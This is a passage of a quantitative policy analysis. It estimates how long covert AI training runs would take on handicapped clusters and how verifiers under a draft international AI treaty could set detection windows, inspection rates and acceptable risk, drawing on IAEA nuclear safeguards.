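Dividing 29.3 days by 0.153 gives a median of **191 days**. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.645 × 0.265), or 1.55, gives a 90 percent interval of **123 to 295 days**. The median is longer than 152 days because the middle of every range is slightly below the example value.

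The estimate uses a bell curve for convenience, which gives the mixed-chip fraction about a 2 percent chance of exceeding 1, but this hardly affects the result. If 4 to 9 percent of chips broke permanently each year, the median would rise by two to five days.

Other clusters of the same size have very different estimates:

| Cluster | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One site, fast links, identical chips, good support | 81 days | 62–105 days |
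| Two to eight sites with fast links inside each, one chip type per site, low-communication training, poor support | 127 days | 90–179 days |
| One site, 100 Gbit/s, mixed chips, poor support | 191 days | 123–295 days |
| One site, 25 Gbit/s, mixed chips, poor support | 306 days | 172–542 days |

Utilization contributes most to the spread, but none of the four factors dominates. An inspector who learned that utilization was exactly in the middle of its range would narrow the interval only from 123–295 days to 134–271 days. If the inspector doesn't know the quality of support, the range for goodput widens to 0.60–0.97, and goodput goes from the smallest contributor to the second largest.

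### When one team does badly at everything

A cluster with poor utilization seems more likely than others to have poor goodput, because the same engineers write the software that overlaps communication with computation, balances the work between chips and restarts the run after a failure. An inexperienced team may do all of it badly. The interval so far treats utilization and goodput as independent.

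If every pair of factors has the same correlation ρ, the variance of ln T becomes

σ_T² = (1 − ρ) × (sum of the variances) + ρ × (sum of the standard deviations)²

| Correlation | 90% interval for T |
|---|---|
| 0 | 123–295 days |
| 0.5 | 96–377 days |
| 1 | 81–452 days |

The median stays at 191 days. With a correlation of 1, all four factors take their best values at one end of the interval and their worst values at the other. The best case takes 81 days, the same as the undisturbed reference run, so a very good team could make up for all three handicaps through higher utilization.

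The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, because there is no data from which to calculate it for covert clusters. Some effects also work in the opposite direction. Slow links slow training more when utilization is high, and the top of the utilization range depends on FP8, which a cluster with A100s can't fully use.

Correlation between the factors matters for a verifier because it makes short runs more likely, as well as long ones. This handicapped cluster has a 4 percent chance of finishing the reference run within the draft treaty's 120-day registration period if the factors are independent, and a 13 percent chance if their correlation is 0.5.

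### The stock and the target matter more

All these intervals assume that the verifier knows how many chips the owner has and how much computation the model needs, but it knows neither for an undiscovered cluster. The AI Futures Project's range for a covert Chinese effort, applied to the world's chips at the end of 2025, gives 22,000 to 308,000 H100-equivalents. A plausible range for the computation needed, C, is 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, from the EU's threshold to the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

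Adding these two ranges to the calculation, with the range for the stock treated as an 80 percent interval, gives a median of 29 days and a 90 percent interval of 4 to 238 days. The number of chips accounts for 65 percent of the variance and the amount of computation for 30 percent. Utilization, links, mixed chips and goodput together account for 4 percent, or 10 percent with a correlation of 0.5. Better intelligence about the size of the stock would therefore narrow the estimate far more than better engineering data.

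Inspectors could miss a cluster across much of that range. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that they could detect most unconcealed facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but couldn't rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. With the handicaps from the first example, the reference run would take 305 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents and 30 days on 100,000.

### A stock of 500,000

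A much larger owner might have 500,000 H100-equivalents and want to train a model with 5×10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4 took. That stock would be 0.25 percent of the 200 million H100-equivalents that the AI Futures Project's scenario assumes for the start of 2029. It is within Epoch AI's estimated range for all the chips smuggled into China.

This run needs ten times as much computation as the reference run but has 25 times as many chips, so it takes two-fifths as long. It would take about 33 days if undisturbed, or 61 days with the handicaps from the first example. Using the full ranges gives a median of 76 days, with an interval of 49 to 118 days.

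The 61 days is probably too short for a single synchronous run, because two of the handicaps get worse with scale:

- **Failures.** At Llama 3's failure rate, 500,000 chips would stop about every six minutes. If the whole cluster took ten minutes to restart each time, goodput would be at most 0.38 and the run would take at least 120 days. A goodput of 0.75 requires a system in which most of the chips keep working when one group fails.
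- **Links.** If the extra computation went equally into a larger model and more text, the critical batch size would grow only about 1.7-fold by Zhang and colleagues' rule. The chips would then compute for about 1.1 seconds per step instead of 4.9. Exchanging gradients over 100 Gbit/s links would still take about one second, even with each copy of the model spread over three times as many chips.

No plausible inefficiency would make the run take several years. Even with all four factors at the bottom of their ranges, it would take 181 days. For the run to take a year, the cluster would have to lose 91 percent of its undisturbed speed, and the three handicaps in the example remove only 47 percent.

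An owner can also easily make up for these inefficiencies by having 37,500 chips instead of 20,000. Better algorithms would have the same effect by reducing C. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, they would offset the inefficiencies in about seven months, or 19 months if an agreement slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year. An agreement that relied on inefficiency alone would therefore work only against small stocks, and only for a limited time.

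### How published models of covert projects compare

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, is much more reassuring about covert work than these run lengths are, because it considers how fast a covert project could do research. It focuses on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. Larsen gives the team's best guess that having a tenth of the computing power makes this process six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is currently improving.

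Gan's economic model assumes even less dependence on chips. In its calibration, research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so a tenfold cut in compute makes research 3.2 times slower, which is just outside Larsen's interval.

If Larsen's estimate follows a power law, the exponent is log₁₀ 6, or 0.78. The three relationships can then be compared directly:

| What the compute is for | Exponent | Ten times less compute | The example's handicaps (1.9 times less) |
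|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 1 | 10 times longer | 1.9 times longer |
| Research, using Larsen's estimate | 0.78 | 6 times slower | 1.6 times slower |
| Research, using Gan's assumption | 0.5 | 3.2 times slower | 1.4 times slower |

Poor links and mixed chips therefore delay a research program by a smaller factor than they delay a training run. Both research estimates are assumptions or judgments, and extending Larsen's estimate from tenfold cuts to cuts of other sizes adds uncertainty.

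Research takes far longer in absolute terms, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some writing to the scenario, summarizes the model as leaving 1.5 percent of chips hidden, slightly above the top of the AI Futures Project's published range. With those chips, a covert intelligence explosion would take more than a decade. Yet 1.5 percent of 200 million H100-equivalents is 3 million, enough to finish the 5×10^26 FLOP run in about ten days even with the example's handicaps.

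Both results can be right. Reaching superintelligence would take many experiments and a series of models, but a single run can break a limit on training. So a verifier still needs to check for individual runs that exceed the cap, even if the research is expected to take a decade.

A covert project could also use that decade to reduce C. In the discussion of the scenario's announcement, the AI Futures Project considers a hypothetical project with 100,000 GPUs that improves its algorithms by a factor of ten to a hundred between 2030 and 2040. If the GPUs were H100s, the reference run would take 30 days with the example's handicaps, or three days after a tenfold improvement. Permanent failures at 4 to 9 percent a year would leave 41 to 67 percent of the chips after ten years, so the improved run would take 4.5 to 7.5 days.

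*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) contains the closest published counterpart to this calculation, and it also multiplies separate penalties. For runs divided among groups of chips on ordinary internet connections, the product is between 0.15 and 0.80 of a central cluster's efficiency. These penalties mostly describe how much less the model learns from each operation, so they correspond to a k of about 1.3 to 6.6. The range used here for a few large sites, 1.0 to 1.3, is much lower, partly because there are fewer groups and partly because Rahman extrapolates, mostly pessimistically, from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 groups.

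Rahman also estimates the longest run that would be worthwhile under an agreement that slowed progress. If chips improve 6 percent a year, software improves 50 percent and budgets grow 3 percent, the formula gives 740 days. Even in the worst case, the handicapped cluster would finish in 452 days, so its owner would have no economic reason to abandon the run.

The run lengths above don't include the extra time needed to disguise a run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that the strongest disguise its authors found against power monitoring required 93 percent more computation for the same result. That would lengthen the 152-day run to 294 days. But an owner needs the disguise only where someone is measuring power, so a verifier can't assume this delay for a cluster that nobody has found.

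## Choosing high or low utilization when setting a detection window

A verifier has to plan around one deadline, but the estimates for T are ranges. Of the engineering factors, utilization usually widens these ranges the most. With the usual goodput, the reference run takes 65 days at a utilization of 0.50 and 108 days at 0.30. If a government needs 30 days to act on a finding, inspectors have 35 days to find the run in the first case and 78 in the second.

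### Which assumption is cautious

A cautious developer assumes low utilization so that the run is unlikely to exceed its budget, but a verifier who fears missing a violation should assume high utilization, because an efficient violator finishes sooner.

Underestimating the violator's utilization is worse than overestimating it. If inspectors plan for 0.30 and the violator achieves 0.50, they might find the run on day 78, as planned, but it will have finished on day 65. If they plan for 0.50 and the violator achieves only 0.30, the government will stop the run by day 65, when it is at most 60 percent complete. The inspectors will have worked harder than necessary, but the violator will have no finished model to copy.

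Another reason to assume high utilization is that the verifier knows little about a covert cluster. The owner chooses the engineers and software, and nobody outside can measure the utilization they achieve. Even a cluster that starts with low utilization can improve, as ByteDance's engineers showed when they raised utilization by a factor of 1.58 during one long run.

The best argument for assuming low utilization is that it makes an agreement easier to reach and run. Checking a site every 78 days takes fewer than five visits a year, compared with about ten if it is checked every 35 days. Longer deadlines also give investigators more time to resolve ambiguous evidence before they accuse anyone. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that negotiators of nuclear agreements faced pressure to make verification effective, but also to limit costs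 and disruption and to protect secrets. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, so a light regime could be a first step.

Low utilization may also be the more accurate assumption for a covert cluster. But the nuclear record shows that it is dangerous to rely on a violator having difficulties. An early system for verifying nonproliferation concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. According to Baker, all the weapons programs involved came to light or ended before they produced a weapon, although Iraq came close. An 81-day training run leaves much less time for a lucky discovery than a weapons program does.

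However, too much caution can make the estimate useless. At 100 percent of rated speed, the reference run would take 29 days, less than the 30 days the government takes to respond. A verifier who assumed that speed would conclude that no inspection schedule could work.

### The 16-chip limit in the draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The time such a cluster needs to break one of the treaty's limits depends on its utilization and on which limit it is. The table leaves out goodput because, at Llama 3's failure rate, 16 chips would be interrupted only about once every four months.

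| Computation | U = 0.30 in BF16 | U = 0.50 in BF16 | 50% of the FP8 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring required) | 24 days | 15 days | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (limit for further training of existing models) | 244 days | 146 days | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (limit for new models) | 6.7 years | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 3,300 years | 2,000 years | 1,000 years |

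A commenter on a forum post about the treaty thought its 16-chip limit was too low. The largest known run used 5×10^26 FLOP, and 16 H100s at 50 percent utilization would take almost 2,000 years to do that much computation. The commenter suggested allowing 64 chips, which could match that run in about 50 years if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

One of the treaty's authors replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of target, since the treaty's limit is 10^24 FLOP, 500 times lower than the commenter's target. The author also recommended calculating with FP8. On those assumptions, the commenter's 64 chips would reach the limit in six months. Another commenter doubted that a tenfold improvement in algorithms was a conservative assumption, because the past 50 years had brought more than that.

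The treaty's two-year figure assumes that a violator reaches half of the FP8 rating. That equals a utilization of 1.00 against the BF16 rating, twice the top of the range for a competent team. The large FP8 runs and benchmarks described earlier reached only 19 to 25 percent of the FP8 rating, though Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". A two-server cluster loses less time to communication, but that probably isn't enough to close the gap. Four years is therefore a better estimate for a good team, and two years is a cautious one.

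For the 10^24 limit, that caution does little harm, since even two years is a long time. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft, explains the choice of limits. It says that a run of 730 days would be unprecedentedly long and "might be detected", but that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips. The small cluster therefore delays a violation but doesn't ensure that anyone will notice it.

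Utilization matters more for the 10^23 limit on further training of existing models. A permitted cluster would reach that limit in 73 days on the treaty's assumptions, or in 244 days at a utilization of 0.30 in BF16. If a response takes 30 days, inspectors would have 43 days in the first case and 214 in the second to find a cluster that nobody had to declare.

Other proposals also implicitly set a minimum time for a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* lists two that limit both the size of a run and the speed of the computers. Dividing the size limit by the speed limit gives the shortest possible time. Miotti and colleagues would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, so exceeding the run limit would take at least 3.2 years at full rated speed, or 7.9 years at a utilization of 0.40. Aguirre proposes the same limit on runs but allows ten times the speed. That reduces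 the times to 116 and 289 days, so whether inspections twice a year are enough could depend on the assumed utilization.

### Using a low percentile of T

A verifier can choose between these extremes by deciding how much risk to accept. If α is the acceptable chance that the run finishes first, the requirement is

**P(detection delay + response delay < T) ≥ 1 − α**

For fixed delays, this means that

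**detection window = T_α − response delay**

where T_α is the length that only a share α of runs would beat. With the bell-curve method from the previous section, T_α is the median multiplied by e^(−zσ), where z is 1.645 for an α of 5 percent. Planning around the median would let half of all violators finish in time.

The table gives T_α in days for the reference run. In the last row, the size of the stock and the computation needed also vary over the ranges used earlier.

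| Cluster | α = 50% (median) | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical chips, fast links, good support | 81 | 71 | 66 | 62 | 56 |
| 100 Gbit/s links, mixed chips, poor support | 191 | 153 | 136 | 123 | 103 |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.5 between factors | 191 | 134 | 112 | 96 | 73 |
| The same without correlation, stock and target unknown | 29 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |

For the undisturbed reference run with an α of 5 percent, detection and response together can take up to 62 days. A 30-day response leaves 32 days for detection. Using the median instead would give 51 days. If either delay can vary, the verifier should plan with a value that the delay rarely exceeds.

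A verifier should use the longer deadlines in the second and third rows only if there is good evidence that the cluster has those handicaps. Otherwise, the first row is safer.

The last row shows that this rule can't produce a workable window for a completely unknown stock. The verifier has to choose a cluster size first, and a sensible choice is the largest one that surveillance could miss. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a satellite-image classifier that, in its test data, correctly identified every data center above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) and missed every one below that size. An undisturbed cluster of 10,000 H100s would give a T_α of 125 days at 5 percent, enough for a 30-day response. If an owner could conceal 100,000 H100s, T_α would be 12 days, and the verifier would have to find the chips before training started.

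The 30-day response time is an assumption, and *How to Catch a GPU* can't supply a better figure because it doesn't model what happens after detection. Inspectors would have two days to find the reference run if the response took 60 days, and 47 days if it took 15. Cutting the response time from 30 days to 15 gains as much time as raising the accepted risk from 1 to 20 percent. Governments could get part of that gain by agreeing in advance on how to respond to a violation.

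### Choosing the acceptable risk

The right α depends on how bad a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. Suppose inspectors have evidence of a forbidden run, such as a building with unexplained power use, and believe the run is real with probability p. The government can act at once or let the inspectors investigate until they are sure.

If it acts and there is no run, the false alarm costs F. The expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it waits, a real run has a probability α of finishing before the response, at a cost of M. The expected loss is p × α × M. Waiting is worthwhile until the two losses are equal, which gives

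**α = (F / M) × (1 − p) / p**

At even odds that the run is real, α is simply F/M. The next table applies this to the undisturbed reference run.

| Cost of a missed violation (M) compared with a false alarm (F) | α | Deadline for detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 81 days |
| 5 times | 20% | 71 days |
| 20 times | 5% | 62 days |
| 100 times | 1% | 56 days |

The median is the right deadline only if a missed violation is twice as bad as a false alarm. People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction would put the ratio far higher. But the deadline changes by only 15 days between a ratio of 5 and a ratio of 100, so governments could disagree widely about the ratio and still accept similar deadlines. At very high ratios, the deadline depends on the far end of the bell curve, where there is no data.

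How long the government can wait also depends on the strength of the evidence. When M is 20 times F, the government can wait 79 days if the evidence is probably wrong (p = 0.1), but only 54 if it is probably right (p = 0.9). The calculation assumes that more investigation would settle the question and that acting in time would stop the run. If either assumption is doubtful, the government has less reason to wait.

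### Nuclear deadlines and breakout estimates

The IAEA, short for International Atomic Energy Agency, has to solve a similar problem. It inspects civilian nuclear sites to make sure that nobody diverts material to weapons. For each kind of material it estimates a conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its inspectors work toward timeliness goals, which the IAEA gave in the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary:

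| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Their unirradiated compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume a well-prepared violator, which resembles assuming high utilization. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, they assume that all the facilities exist, the violator has tested the processes, and the bomb's other parts are ready. They also leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the bomb, so the true time is longer.

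The goals are less cautious than the percentile rule because they are at least as long as the top of each range, whereas the rule would start near the bottom and subtract the response time. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) argues that the one-month goal is too long to catch a state making bomb parts from metal in time, and too short for diplomatic pressure to stop it. A state that already has the metal could make the parts in 7 to 10 days. Cochran finds this estimate reasonable because Los Alamos probably made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Cochran adds that limited resources and resistance from member states keep actual inspections less frequent than the goals require.

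The IAEA allows longer goals in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. An AI agreement could similarly start by assuming high utilization, then lengthen the window as inspectors become more confident that they know where the chips are. For checks of nuclear accounts, the 2001 glossary also gives two standard probabilities of detecting a diversion, 90 percent ("high") and 20 percent ("low"). The glossary uses α for the probability of a false alarm, which is usually 5 percent or less, while α here refers to violations that inspectors catch too late.

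Estimates of nuclear breakout, the time a state needs to make enough material for a bomb once it decides to, also depend on how well machines perform:

breakout time = enrichment work needed / (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, and engineers measure their output in separative work units. Cochran quotes the nuclear expert Marvin Miller's example of a plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year, enough to produce 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium. If each centrifuge produces 5 units a year, the plant has 1,000 centrifuges and a breakout time of one year. An analyst who assumed only 3 units per centrifuge would estimate 20 months, which is eight months too long.

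Miller also notes that inspectors couldn't verify the capacity an operator stated, so an operator could understate it. A verifier would have the same trouble verifying a covert cluster's utilization. The amount of work needed is also open to dispute, because starting from low-enriched uranium greatly reduces it, much as building on an existing AI model reduces C.

A forum post from September 2026 applies the idea of breakout time to a pause in AI development. The author draws on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year from a bomb. The author would define the pause by how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI models to gravely dangerous ones. A pause that allowed more capable models could then have the same breakout time if it allowed fewer chips.

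The author proposes an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years, because progress in AI is hard to predict and the true figure might be only one year. This is in effect a low-percentile rule. If three years is the median and one year the 5th percentile, σ is 0.67, two and a half times the value for the handicapped reference cluster. This wide margin seems reasonable, because breakout includes research as well as training, and AI models can speed up the research. But even with a breakout time of two years, inspectors might have less than two years to find each run, because a project could complete several runs the size of the reference run in that time.

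### Inspecting a sample of declared chips

For chips the verifier already knows about, utilization affects how many chips to inspect more than how soon to inspect them. Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the parameters in its memory. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips, and finding one chip with a fingerprint from a forbidden run would be enough to prove a violation.

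If the run uses a small share of the owner's chips, Shavit's formula simplifies to

**inspections per year ≈ 365 × ln(1 / (1 − d)) × chips owned / (chip-days in the run × s)**

where d is the desired probability of detection and s is the chance that a chip used in the run has saved a fingerprint. With one fingerprint every ten days on average and monthly inspections, s is 1 − e^(−3), or 0.95.

Shavit cautiously assumes that training uses 100 percent of a chip's rated speed. A run then needs fewer chip-days, so each inspection is less likely to find one of its chips. Suppose an owner has one million H100s, and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of detecting a run the size of the reference run. At full rated speed, the run takes 585,000 chip-days, and inspectors need about 1,500 inspections a year. At the reference run's 36 percent of rated speed, it takes 1.63 million chip-days, and they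 need about 540.

The extra caution here would require only roughly one more inspector, since Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. By contrast, a utilization of 100 percent made the deadline for a covert run impossible to meet.

The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. If an owner used fewer chips for longer, each round of inspections would be less likely to detect the run, but there would be more rounds. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its original length would reduce the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time never reduces that chance.

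These figures are for finding a run within a month after it ends. To catch it sooner, Shavit suggests setting the threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size and inspecting chips continuously. A threshold of a quarter of that size would require about four times as many inspections, or 6,000 a year in the example at full rated speed.

The workload also grows with the world's computing power. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could look for runs of about 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The same calculation gives about 1,550 inspectors for the 200 million H100-equivalents that the AI Futures Project's scenario assumes for the start of 2029. These inspections do not help with chips missing from the verifier's list, for which T still sets the deadline.

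### When the clock starts

T begins with the first training step, which outsiders are unlikely to see. They are more likely to notice that chips have gone missing or that a building has started drawing a lot of power.

The IAEA counts from the diversion of material. An AI verifier could similarly count from the diversion of chips, and the draft treaty would help by requiring 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moves them. The time needed to install the chips could lengthen the window. xAI needed 92 days to install the second 100,000 chips in its cluster. If every violator needed that long, inspectors could have 124 days instead of 32 from the diversion to find the reference run.

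But an owner might have the building, power and network ready before diverting any chips. The IAEA adds no time for building facilities because it assumes they already exist. A cautious AI verifier would likewise start the detection window at diversion and add no time for installation.

The first power draw is a later starting point. Owners normally test the hardware before training, so counting from that date is still cautious, but inspectors often won't know it. Suppose they find a running cluster, and earlier evidence shows it was idle 40 days ago. The run could be 40 days old, so if T_α is 62 days, only 22 days may remain, fewer than the 30 the government needs to respond. A verifier therefore needs a faster procedure for clusters it finds late.

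A run can start just after a regular check, so the interval between checks can be no longer than the detection window (32 days in the example), even if every check is certain to find a run. If a check can miss a run, the interval has to be shorter.

### Revising the window

A window based on old utilization figures can soon become too long. Reported utilization rose from 21 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 55 percent for MegaScale in 2024. With the usual goodput, the reference run would take 155 days at 21 percent and 59 days at 55 percent. A new number format can also make the window too long, so the verifier should track useful FLOP/s per chip as well as the utilization percentage.

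A fall in reported utilization doesn't justify a longer window if it comes from sparse models, because they also need less computation. Even at Beam's 21 percent utilization, the reference cluster could finish Beam's pre-training in about ten days. The verifier should revise the utilization and computation figures together, using the kind of model that a violator could finish soonest.

Better algorithms may require even more frequent revisions. MIRI says newer data suggest that the computation needed for a given ability is falling by much more than a factor of three a year. Even at threefold a year, the 62-day deadline for the reference run would shrink to 30 days in about eight months, leaving no time for detection before a 30-day response. If an agreement slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the same reduction would take about 22 months.

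Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could immediately change the limits on training runs and unmonitored clusters if delay posed a security risk. The changes would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved them. Since either country could block an extension, a verifier can't count on emergency changes to last and should schedule regular revisions from the start.
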